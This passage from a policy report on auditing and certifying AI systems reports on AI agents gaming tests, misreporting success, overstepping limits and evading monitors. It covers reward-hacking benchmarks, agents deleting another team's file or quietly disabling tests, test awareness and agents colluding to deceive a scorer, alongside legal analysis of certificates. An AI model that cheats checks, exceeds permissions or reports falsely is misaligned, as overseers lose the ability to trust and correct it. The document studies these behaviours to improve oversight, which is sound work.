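Someone also has to check the auditors' work, as the back-checks did in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron. It would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, under government-approved standards. American companies still pay their own financial auditors, but the PCAOB inspects samples of the audits, and the law that created it bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

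Inspection seems to improve audits. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the US, using the fact that some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their accounting firms. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more willing to report that a client might fail or had serious weaknesses in its controls. Unlike the Gujarat comparison, this one wasn't randomized, but it points the same way.

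An overseer also needs protection from the firms it inspects. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB, the US audit overseer, and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, so it could improve the files before the inspections. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle these and other charges. An AI overseer would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors and developers, so it would need cooling-off rules at least as much as they do.

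## Comparing certificates across vendors and keeping them current

Even when auditors are honest and free of pressure, they can give the same certificate to very different products, because the certificate shows only that a product passed, not by how much. Suppose Vendor A and Vendor B both sell programs that summarise patient records, and both pass an audit that lets at most 2% of summaries leave out an allergy. In the test, A's program left out an allergy in 1.9% of summaries and B's in 0.2%. A hospital that produces 10,000 summaries a year for patients with allergies could expect about 190 omissions from A's program and 20 from B's.

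Even the percentages may not be comparable. A's auditor might have tested version 4.2 on typed records only, while B's auditor tested a newer version on both typed and handwritten ones. Handwriting is harder to read, so B's lead would be larger than it looks. If instead only A's test had included handwriting, A might be the better program. Assessments under ISO/IEC 42001 could differ even more, because A might treat missed allergies as its most serious risk and B might choose data theft.

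### How test settings change a score

Small changes in a test can alter the result as much as switching models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a test in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 frontier models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. With the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. The models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, and cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. When Dreadnode listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although some models cheated more after a warning.

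Two vendors could build on the same model and end up with very different products because one wrote better instructions. A certificate that names only the model would not show that difference.

Results also depend on what the assessor counts. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes a public contest in which people attacked 50 AI agents from ten developers. The talk reports a 100% success rate for the attackers, apparently because they made every agent commit at least one violation, but it also reports only about one violation in every 25 chats. The same contest could therefore truthfully be described as one in which the agents resisted attack in about 96% of chats or one in which every agent failed.

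Someone also has to decide whether a model cheated. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at this, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when a model uses one. Any two assessors should then get the same count, but it will cover only the planted loopholes.

### Gray Swan's comparison of twenty models

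The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker avoids some of these problems by giving competing models the same tests. It has 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking that measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For that benchmark, Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, calculated the share of runs in which the agent cheated in each scenario, and averaged the results.

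*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

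| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google makes both Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon, but Flash cheated almost eight times as often. An accurate audit of how Google manages AI might not help a buyer tell these models apart, so a certificate for the company can't stand for each of its products. Buyers can't safely rely on the company's name either. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated more often than Gemini 4 Neon.

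A pass mark would hide most of this information. If a certificate allowed cheating in up to 20% of runs, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Hydrogen would both qualify, although Hydrogen cheated 23 times as often. A limit of 5% would separate those two, but Claude Opus 5.5 could easily pass one month and fail a repeat of the same test the next, because its score of 4.1% has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. A certificate that printed the score and the interval would let readers see how close the result was to the limit.

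The ranking also changes with the risk being tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions (indirect prompt injection). A hospital whose agent reads letters from outside might care more about that result than about cheating, while a software company might have the opposite priority. Anyone who issues a single "safe" badge has to decide for the buyer which risks matter more.

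Another benchmark measures the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries, and about a 50% chance in 50 tries. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from failures and a good safeguard may stop every variation of one trick. But the chance that one attempt succeeds is still different from the chance that a determined attacker eventually does, and a vendor will prefer to advertise the per-attempt score because it is lower.

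Scores from different testers are even harder to combine. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI ran five frontier models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1%. UK AISI counts a run as cheating when the model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor it uses to find these cases may miss some. UK AISI's rates vary much less than Gray Swan's, but the tasks, models and definitions all differ, so an 8% from one tester can't be compared with an 8% from the other.

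Gray Swan's comparison also has limits. It tests models in Gray Swan's scenarios, whereas a hospital buys a finished program with the vendor's instructions, tools and checks around the model. The chemical-weapons benchmark covers 54 models, but the one on cheating covers only 20. The low scores are also based on few events. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate of 0.8% is one run in 125, so a few more instances would change its score a lot, though it would still be far below Grok 4.7's.

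The company also has customers among the developers it ranks or might rank. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises private pre-release tests, including comparisons with competitors' models. Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) describes a contest with $300,000 in prizes for people who find ways to defeat leading companies' models. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for the public evaluations itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It is also developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests. The published results show no obvious favour to Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November contest. Still, a company that sells tests to developers gains from public attention to its rankings and may not want to offend a large client, so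 a second tester's results would be valuable.

### Four ways to mistake a part for the whole

The gap between the two Gemini models shows how someone could commit "portfolio blindness", one of four abstraction errors that Brundage and colleagues warn against. In this error, an auditor examines one of a company's products, usually the best known, and readers assume that the rest are much the same. Developers often sell a smaller, cheaper model beside their flagship, and a vendor with millions of records to summarise has good reason to use the cheaper one. Even a flawless audit of the flagship may therefore not cover the model the vendor uses.

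"Configuration drift" happens when a product changes after the audit but keeps its name. For example, a vendor might get its certificate in December with a program built on Gemini 4 Neon, then switch to Gemini 3.8 Flash in March to save money. Buyers would see the same program and badge, but the replacement model cheats far more often in Gray Swan's tests. Drift can also come from a change that nobody considers a safety decision. If doctors complain that summaries are too long, an engineer might tell the program to keep them under 100 words, and the summaries might start to omit the allergies listed at the end of each record.

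AI systems that are safe on their own can also be unsafe when combined. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 AI agents built from six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's attempt, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

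An auditor who tested each of those agents alone might have passed them all. The problem can also arise outside a planned experiment, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 show. Faisal writes that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity test but exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A hospital that uses one program to summarise records and another to order drugs would need someone to test them together, even if each had its own certificate.

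The remaining error is to treat strong product security as proof that the company itself is secure. A developer's chatbot might refuse every request for help with a weapon, while a thief could copy the model's weights using a contractor's stolen password. The thief could then run the model without the filters that the auditor tested, and could often train away its refusals. On a smaller scale, a vendor might encrypt patient records in its product but leave a copy in a test database that every engineer can open.

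Auditing the whole company would catch more of these errors, which is why Brundage and colleagues recommend it. It also costs more and can leave the auditor little time for each product. If an audit of a developer with thirty models allows two days for each, a buyer who needs one of them may learn less than from a month-long audit of that model alone. An organisation-wide report is most useful when it lists which products the auditor tested and which the auditor only read about.

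### What each assurance level can rule out

Two audits with the same scope may deserve different amounts of trust if one auditor saw more. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference, ranging from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous verification that a company could not defeat by lying.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can establish | Deliberate deception | Suggested use |
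|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited access, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly properties of a particular system, if the company's information is true | May go unnoticed | A baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | May still go unnoticed | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
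| AAL-3 | Deep access, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Most claims about systems and internal processes | Much harder to hide, but possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough continuing access to verify the company's claims independently | That no deception large enough to matter has taken place | Ruled out | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 audit can rule out many honest mistakes. If a developer accidentally tested its safeguards on an old version, a competent auditor should notice that the version numbers don't match. The audit is much less likely to catch a developer that has altered the numbers. A compliant company and one that forges its logs well would both pass an audit that only reads those logs, so a pass does little to distinguish them (in Bayes' rule, its likelihood ratio is near 1).

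An auditor's chance of catching false records depends more on access than on time. Suppose a company keeps 400 incident records and has falsified 40 of them. An auditor who picks 20 at random and compares them with the original computer logs has about an 88% chance of finding at least one false record. If the company picks the 20, the chance is close to zero, however many weeks the auditor spends reading them. At AAL-2 the auditor would see more internal evidence and depend less on the company's choices, so the company would have to involve more people and alter more documents to hide a lie. A determined company could still keep a second set of records or leave a model out of the inventory.

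The levels would help readers even before anyone reaches the upper two. A hospital that saw "AAL-1" printed beside a pass would at least know that the auditor mostly took the company's information on trust. But the label only ranks audits by depth. The hospital would learn nothing about allergies from an AAL-2 audit of cybersecurity, and a careful AAL-1 test of the summaries might be far more useful to it. Buyers might also mistake AAL-2 for a grade of the product, so that a mediocre developer with a thorough audit looks safer than a good one with a shallow audit.

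### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

Even deep audits usually test a model in staged situations, where it may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Anthropic acknowledges this possibility in its own alignment audits. It chose its main examples from runs in which the model never said that it was in a test, but a model might notice without saying so. Anthropic adds that models' rates of bad behaviour may differ partly because testers did not find the version of the set-up that would most readily provoke each model. A low score can therefore mean that the model behaves well or that the test did not bring out its bad behaviour.

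This matters for the top of Gray Swan's table. OpenAI's own system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), found that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model never cheats when it recognises a test, then:

*measured cheating rate = cheating rate when unaware × share of tests it fails to recognise*

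Suppose a model would cheat in 4% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and doesn't cheat in those. Its measured rate would be 4% × 20%, or 0.8%. These inputs are invented, and nothing shows that they fit GPT-6.2 Astra, whose low score may be entirely genuine. Recognising tests could also raise the measured rate, because a model that believes nothing real is at stake may be more willing to take shortcuts. The calculation shows only that a model with a true rate of 4% could score 0.8%, so a tester needs some estimate of how often the model recognises tests before treating its score as its true rate.

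Records of ordinary work avoid much of this difficulty. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of sessions and severe cases of agents evading monitors in about 2%, though the two groups may overlap. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work, or reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it. A company that runs 500 sessions a day could expect about ten with a seriously misleading report of success, if its sessions were similar. Such figures can't replace tests, because some behavior, such as how a model handles a request for a weapon, needs to be checked before real requests arrive. But they can help check whether test results broadly match how models behave in real use.

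Testers from rival companies have the same trouble imitating real use. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that when the two companies tested each other's models, Anthropic said its tests put models in difficult or high-stakes simulated situations rather than ordinary ones. It added that no single team could explore all the useful ideas for such tests. These tests are a worthwhile way to look for rare, dangerous behaviour, but the rate at which it appears in an extreme simulation is a poor guide to how often it will appear on a hospital ward.

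Models can also get good scores by cheating. According to NIST, CAISI built a program to search the records of its agent tests and found two kinds of cheating. In "solution contamination", the model finds a published or leaked answer. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. Both make a weak model look capable, which can mislead buyers. They can also mislead regulators, because a developer might wrongly conclude that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, or might attribute a high score to leaked answers when the model really has the ability.

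### Making results comparable

A common report format would be the cheapest improvement, because companies already have the information when the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. For the two hospital vendors, a useful report would also state the exact version tested, the instructions and tools in place, the kinds of records, the number of summaries, who judged them, and the error rate with its uncertainty. A buyer could then see that vendor A's 1.9% error rate came from typed records only.

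A format can't make different tests equivalent; evaluators must also agree on how to run them. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science offered some common guidance in *Best Practice*, a document for third-party evaluators. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including Britain, Japan, Kenya and the US. *Best Practice* recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders to compare models, but it is more flexible about prompts and settings. Evaluators should hold these constant to find out whether a particular prompt works better for one model than another, but should give each model the prompt that suits it to find out the most it can do.

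In the hospital's case, the same nurses should mark both vendors' summaries by the same rules, but each vendor should keep its own instructions, because those are part of what the hospital would buy. In a test for dangerous knowledge, a poor prompt could make a capable model look harmless, so the evaluator should instead work hard to get the best performance out of every model.

The document also advises evaluators to check automatic scoring against human judgment on a representative sample, and to keep test conditions close to real use. It warns that people who automate scoring may drift towards measuring whatever a machine can mark easily. For example, a program can quickly check whether the word "penicillin" appears in a summary, but it can't as easily check whether a tired doctor would understand the warning.

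However, it mostly covers automated tests of model capabilities, and leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. This excludes Gray Swan's test of cheating by agents and many of the tests that frontier certification would need most. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so a certifier can't use it to decide whether a 2% rate of missing allergies should be a pass.

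Another remedy is blind test data, which developers can't see in advance. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, as MLCommons does with AILuminate's official prompts, but a developer that runs its own model receives every question the tester sends and could in principle keep them. The tester can ask the developer to promise to delete the questions, and can also regularly write new ones and publish the old ones. Publishing retired questions would also let outsiders judge whether the test was any good.

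### Expiry and retesting

A yearly expiry date fits how audits are billed better than how software changes. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state the assumptions it rests on and lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. The summariser's certificate might lapse if the vendor changes the underlying model, gives the program a new tool or starts accepting handwritten records, or if an incident contradicts the finding. A public register would have to show the certificate's current status, because a vendor can leave an outdated PDF on its website.

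Deciding which changes should void a certificate is difficult. If correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions voids it, a vendor that updates its program every week will hardly ever have a valid certificate, and may delay a useful fix to avoid another audit. If only a "major" change voids it, the vendor will be tempted to call every change minor. An automatic test after each update avoids part of this problem, because the result determines whether another audit is needed.

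Such a test needs a large enough sample. Suppose the program normally leaves an allergy out of 1% of summaries, and the vendor checks 200 summaries after each update and alerts the auditor if at least five have an omission. If an update triples the error rate to 3%, the check will miss it about 28% of the time. It will also raise a false alarm after about one harmless update in 20, or two or three times a year for a vendor that updates weekly. Checking 1,000 summaries would distinguish the two rates much better, since about 10 omissions would be expected at the normal rate and 30 at the higher one, but the vendor would have to pay nurses to read five times as many summaries.

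Brundage and colleagues propose that how often something is checked should depend on how quickly it changes. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture in depth, and return after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, including the system's settings and its answers to outside users. AIUC-1's quarterly tests are a step in this direction, but an update in the first week of a quarter could affect patients for almost three months before the next test.

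With continuous monitoring, someone outside the vendor has to receive the results, or the vendor could ignore a bad week. The monitor can also miss things, as UK AISI says of its own, and a product that changes daily might drift slowly enough that no single day triggers an alarm. Comparing each day's results with the original audit, as well as with the previous day's results, would catch some of that drift. The certifier may also have no right to read patient records. The vendor could run a fixed set of invented records through the live program every night and send only those results, but the set would need regular replacement and would never contain every odd abbreviation that staff use on a real ward.

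## What a certificate is worth to a regulator when the law already applies

Even an honest, recent and specific certificate can count for nothing when an official enforces a statute, because its legal weight depends on the law the company has to obey. Such laws range from giving outside checks no weight to requiring a product to pass one before it can be sold.

| Legal effect | Example | What the text provides |
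|---|---|---|
| None | California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and a certificate earns them no legal benefit |
| Background information | GDPR, the EU's data-protection law | Certification does not reduce a company's responsibility, but authorities consider it when they set a fine |
| Evidence of reasonable care | California's SB 813 | In a lawsuit over harm, an audit to an identified standard is relevant but does not decide the case |
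| Safe harbour | COPPA, the US law on children's online privacy | The law treats a website as compliant if it follows guidelines that the FTC has approved |
| Presumption of conformity | EU AI Act | Authorities presume that whoever meets an officially cited standard meets the legal requirements it covers |
| Delegated approval | EU law on medical devices | The maker of a higher-risk device cannot sell it without a certificate from an approved private body |

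The middle of this order is debatable. A safe harbour can protect a company more completely than a presumption that an authority can rebut, but it usually covers one narrow programme, while a presumption can apply across a whole market.

Suppose the law requires the hospital's vendor to test its summariser adequately, and an official doubts that it did. If the certificate has no legal effect, the vendor has to produce its test records, as an uncertified rival would. If the law presumes that a certified vendor complied, the official has to find evidence that the testing fell short. An agency with six inspectors and two thousand vendors would seldom look for that evidence, so in practice the presumption may settle most cases.

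### Laws that give a certificate little or no weight

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has applied since January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then follow it. The framework must describe how the developer uses national and international standards and third-party assessments of its models. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

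A developer could mention its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in its SB 53 framework to help answer the question about standards. The certificate would not be a defence if the developer then ignored that framework. SB 53 does not require an outside audit either. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, noted in July that California had still not enacted any independent auditing requirement for AI.

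According to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims. A private certificate could help with those checks, but nothing in the law lets it replace them.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar frameworks from large developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. It doesn't protect certified developers either.

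The GDPR gives certification a little more weight. Article 42 lets companies have their handling of personal data certified for up to three years at a time, but states that a certificate "does not reduce the responsibility" of the company for obeying the law. Elsewhere, the regulation lets a company use the certificate as one element in showing that it complies, and Article 83 lists certification among the factors an authority weighs when it decides on a fine.

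If two vendors lose the same number of patient records and only one is certified, the certified vendor might be fined less because it can show that it took security seriously. It might also be fined more if the certificate proves that it knew about a precaution and skipped it. A certificate counts under Article 42 of the GDPR only if its criteria were approved under the GDPR and it comes from a body that certifies products, processes or services. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates don't qualify because the standard covers management systems, but a vendor can still show one to the authority as ordinary evidence.

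### The standards that count under the EU AI Act

European product law has used the presumption of conformity for decades. According to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission asks one or more of the three recognised standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard, reviews the result, and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Manufacturers who rely on a standard cited there are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law. An authority can still investigate a product and show that it breaks the rules, so "automatically" is a little strong.

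Article 40 of the AI Act applies this procedure to high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models. A standard that is not cited in the Official Journal creates no presumption of compliance, however many companies hold certificates for it. ISO/IEC 42001 is not cited there, so a certificate for it alone does not lead EU officials to presume that a company complies with the Act.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as the first standard written to support the act. It sets requirements for the quality management systems of companies that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert reports that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. A company with ISO/IEC 42001 certification has probably done some of the work already. But ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company decide what its AI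 management should achieve, while EN 18286 is meant to meet the act's requirements, so an official would want to see that the company had also done what ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't cover.

Even EN 18286 supports a presumption only for the legal requirements it covers. The act also requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, and a vendor can't show that its summaries meet this requirement by pointing to its quality management. The vendor will need either its own evidence or further standards, most of which the European bodies haven't finished.

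The presumption also comes from meeting the standard, so a company doesn't necessarily need a certificate to claim it. For most of the stand-alone systems on the act's high-risk list, the provider assesses itself, signs a declaration and keeps technical documents for the authorities. A provider's own judgment that it meets a cited standard can therefore carry a legal presumption, while an accredited auditor's certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 carries none. This is easier to understand from the Commission's side, because the Commission has reviewed the cited standard and the provider is legally answerable for the declaration. Still, when the provider signs the declaration, nobody outside the company has checked whether the system meets the standard.

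The presumption has little effect for now because the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including AI used in hiring, education and credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report (2026) gives a date of 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, and adds that the delay leaves time to publish the standards. It also reports that market surveillance authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, though a country can use them only once it has set up its authorities.

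In December 2026, an official may therefore have the power to inspect a high-risk system and one cited standard to compare it with, but no high-risk duties to enforce for another year. If the hospital's summariser counts as a medical device, its AI Act duties will still be more than a year and a half away, although medical device law already applies to it. In the meantime, the vendor can truthfully advertise that it meets EN 18286. A buyer could take that as a sign of preparation, but not as a finding by any authority.

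Other parts of the act do apply. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says that since 2 December 2026 the act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent. A management certificate has no bearing on whether a system can generate either.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €50 billion in sales could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendments also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

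No cited standard covers these developers' duties yet. Until one does, Articles 53 and 55 let a developer rely on a code of practice to show that it complies. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies and others, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that declines, as Meta did, must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

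The Commission has said that it will concentrate on checking whether signatories to the EU code of practice keep to it, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signing therefore makes inspections more predictable, but it doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity. No assessor examined the signatories before they signed, though "Signatory to the EU code of practice" might look like a certificate on a sales page.

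The code's safety chapter, which covers models that might cause very large-scale harm, asks signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators in addition to doing their own testing. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception is sensible while so few teams can do the work, but the Commission will need to check how hard the developer looked.

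### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

The fullest American debate about what companies should get for being certified was over SB 813, the California bill on independent verification organisations. Under the March 2025 version, a company sued over injury or property damage had a complete defence if one of these private bodies had certified the AI system at the time, unless the company had caused the harm intentionally. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

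The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis written for the first senators to hear the bill, gives the example of a company that buys certified software for a fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, sends the cars out anyway and kills a pedestrian. The family could sue neither the company nor the developer. Companies would also have had a reason not to look for dangers in a certified system, according to the analysis, since knowing about them might make the harm look intentional. It predicts that certifiers would compete by lowering their standards, because developers would pay them for what amounted to immunity.

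Supporters of the bill, including academics, answered that independent experts could keep up with AI better than traditional agencies could. This is a fair argument for having certifiers, but it doesn't show that a victim should lose the right to sue. Trial lawyers pointed out that courts can already consider whether a company followed a good standard.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), by May 2025 the bill would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless someone showed otherwise. This gives developers much less protection than it seems to, because a person who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway, and under the Judiciary Committee's amendment a court could set the presumption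 aside once it found evidence to the contrary.

The version of SB 813 that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 omits the liability shield and public commission of earlier drafts. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, under which the fact that someone performed an audit to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Failing to meet such a standard doesn't create liability by itself. Nobody has to hire a verifier, and the state must publish a statement that it is not endorsing any AI system.

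The wording covers an audit that someone has "performed" and doesn't require the company to have passed. If the vendor's auditor reported in March that the program dropped allergies from handwritten records, and a patient died in June, the family's lawyer would want the jury to see that report. A developer that commissions an audit for protection could be creating evidence against itself. This might discourage some companies from asking for a thorough audit, though a company that wants to find its faults should still prefer one.

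The clause covers lawsuits over harm, so it doesn't govern how the attorney general weighs an audit when enforcing SB 53. It is also of little use yet. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for verifiers. Those criteria will let verifiers charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, provided that neither the fee nor its size depends on the result.

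Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. BSA, a software trade group, had called the plan for state-approved verifiers premature because California has no general requirement for private companies to have their AI audited. BSA is right that there is no such requirement, but it seems better to set standards for auditors before anyone has to hire one.

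### Defences in Texas and Colorado

Texas offers a narrower protection. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as developing a system to encourage people to harm themselves. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. An internal review counts if the company also substantially complies with NIST's risk-management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

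A vendor could argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is such a framework and offer its certificate as evidence that it complied. But the defence also requires the vendor to have found the violation, so a vendor that obtained the certificate and then never reviewed its product could not use the defence. This is a better design than the first version of SB 813 because the company earns its protection by looking for problems.

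Colorado's AI Act of 2024 offered a defence to a company that discovered and cured a violation, for example through adversarial testing or an internal review, and otherwise complied with ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework or an equivalent. A certificate alone was therefore not enough, and the burden of proof was on the company. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026 before it had applied, and lawmakers kept arguing about its contents, so a company should check that the defence survives in the current text before relying on it. Plenty of sales material from 2024 and 2025 still presents ISO/IEC 42001 as legal protection in Colorado.

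### Audits that the law requires

Illinois has gone further than California by making audits compulsory for large frontier developers. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that the law, SB 315, requires an independent audit every year and sets rules on the auditor's access, keeping records and publishing the results. The audits start in 2028. A new Virginia law asks a legislative commission to recommend how the state might license auditors.

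Unlike many voluntary audits, a compulsory audit has a known scope and gives officials a right to see the outcome. A developer that hires an Illinois auditor has met its duty to have an audit. The auditor then examines whether the developer has met its other duties, and the state can disagree with the auditor's answer. A voluntary certificate from an earlier year might save the auditor some time, but it can't replace the yearly audit unless it satisfies the same requirements.

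Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a similar proposal in June 2026, a discussion draft titled the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Licensed private verifiers would judge whether frontier developers obeyed the act and whether their safeguards were adequate. Under the draft, safeguards are adequate if they are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. An auditor can count log files or rerun a test, but weighing a new model's benefits against a small chance of mass death is as much a political judgment as a technical one, and two competent verifiers could easily reach opposite answers.

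The draft, which has no bill number, would penalise developers up to $1 million for each violation of its transparency rules, counting each day separately, so a month's delay in publishing a framework could cost $30 million. But if a company shares information with CAISI under the section that sets out the centre's duties, no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the activity it describes. One of those duties is to analyse the verifiers' reports. Read broadly, the restriction could prevent a regulator from acting on a report of a serious fault that it already holds, though a narrower reading would cover only what companies volunteer. A final bill would need to settle this, because companies are more candid with an agency that can't punish them, but the public gains little if no agency that can punish them learns what they disclosed.

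Australia has announced a plan but has not yet published a law. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that on 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a new regulator, with significant penalties for frontier companies that break its standards. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and quickly notify the government of incidents. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after an OpenAI model got into a data portal linked to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Capital Brief reported in July that the government planned to introduce its AI standards legislation in early 2027.

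The announcement leaves open who would choose the evaluators and what a company would gain from a favourable evaluation. If the legislation only obliges companies to let evaluators in, the regulator still decides whether they comply. If it treats a favourable report as proof of compliance, Australia will be delegating that decision to the evaluators. Other governments have already tried this with children's websites and breast implants.

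### Children's websites

Congress passed COPPA in 1998 to make websites get a parent's permission before they collect personal information from children under 13. The act lets private programmes write their own guidelines. A website that follows guidelines approved by the FTC counts as compliant with the main privacy rules. Each programme has to review its members at least once a year and discipline those that fall short.

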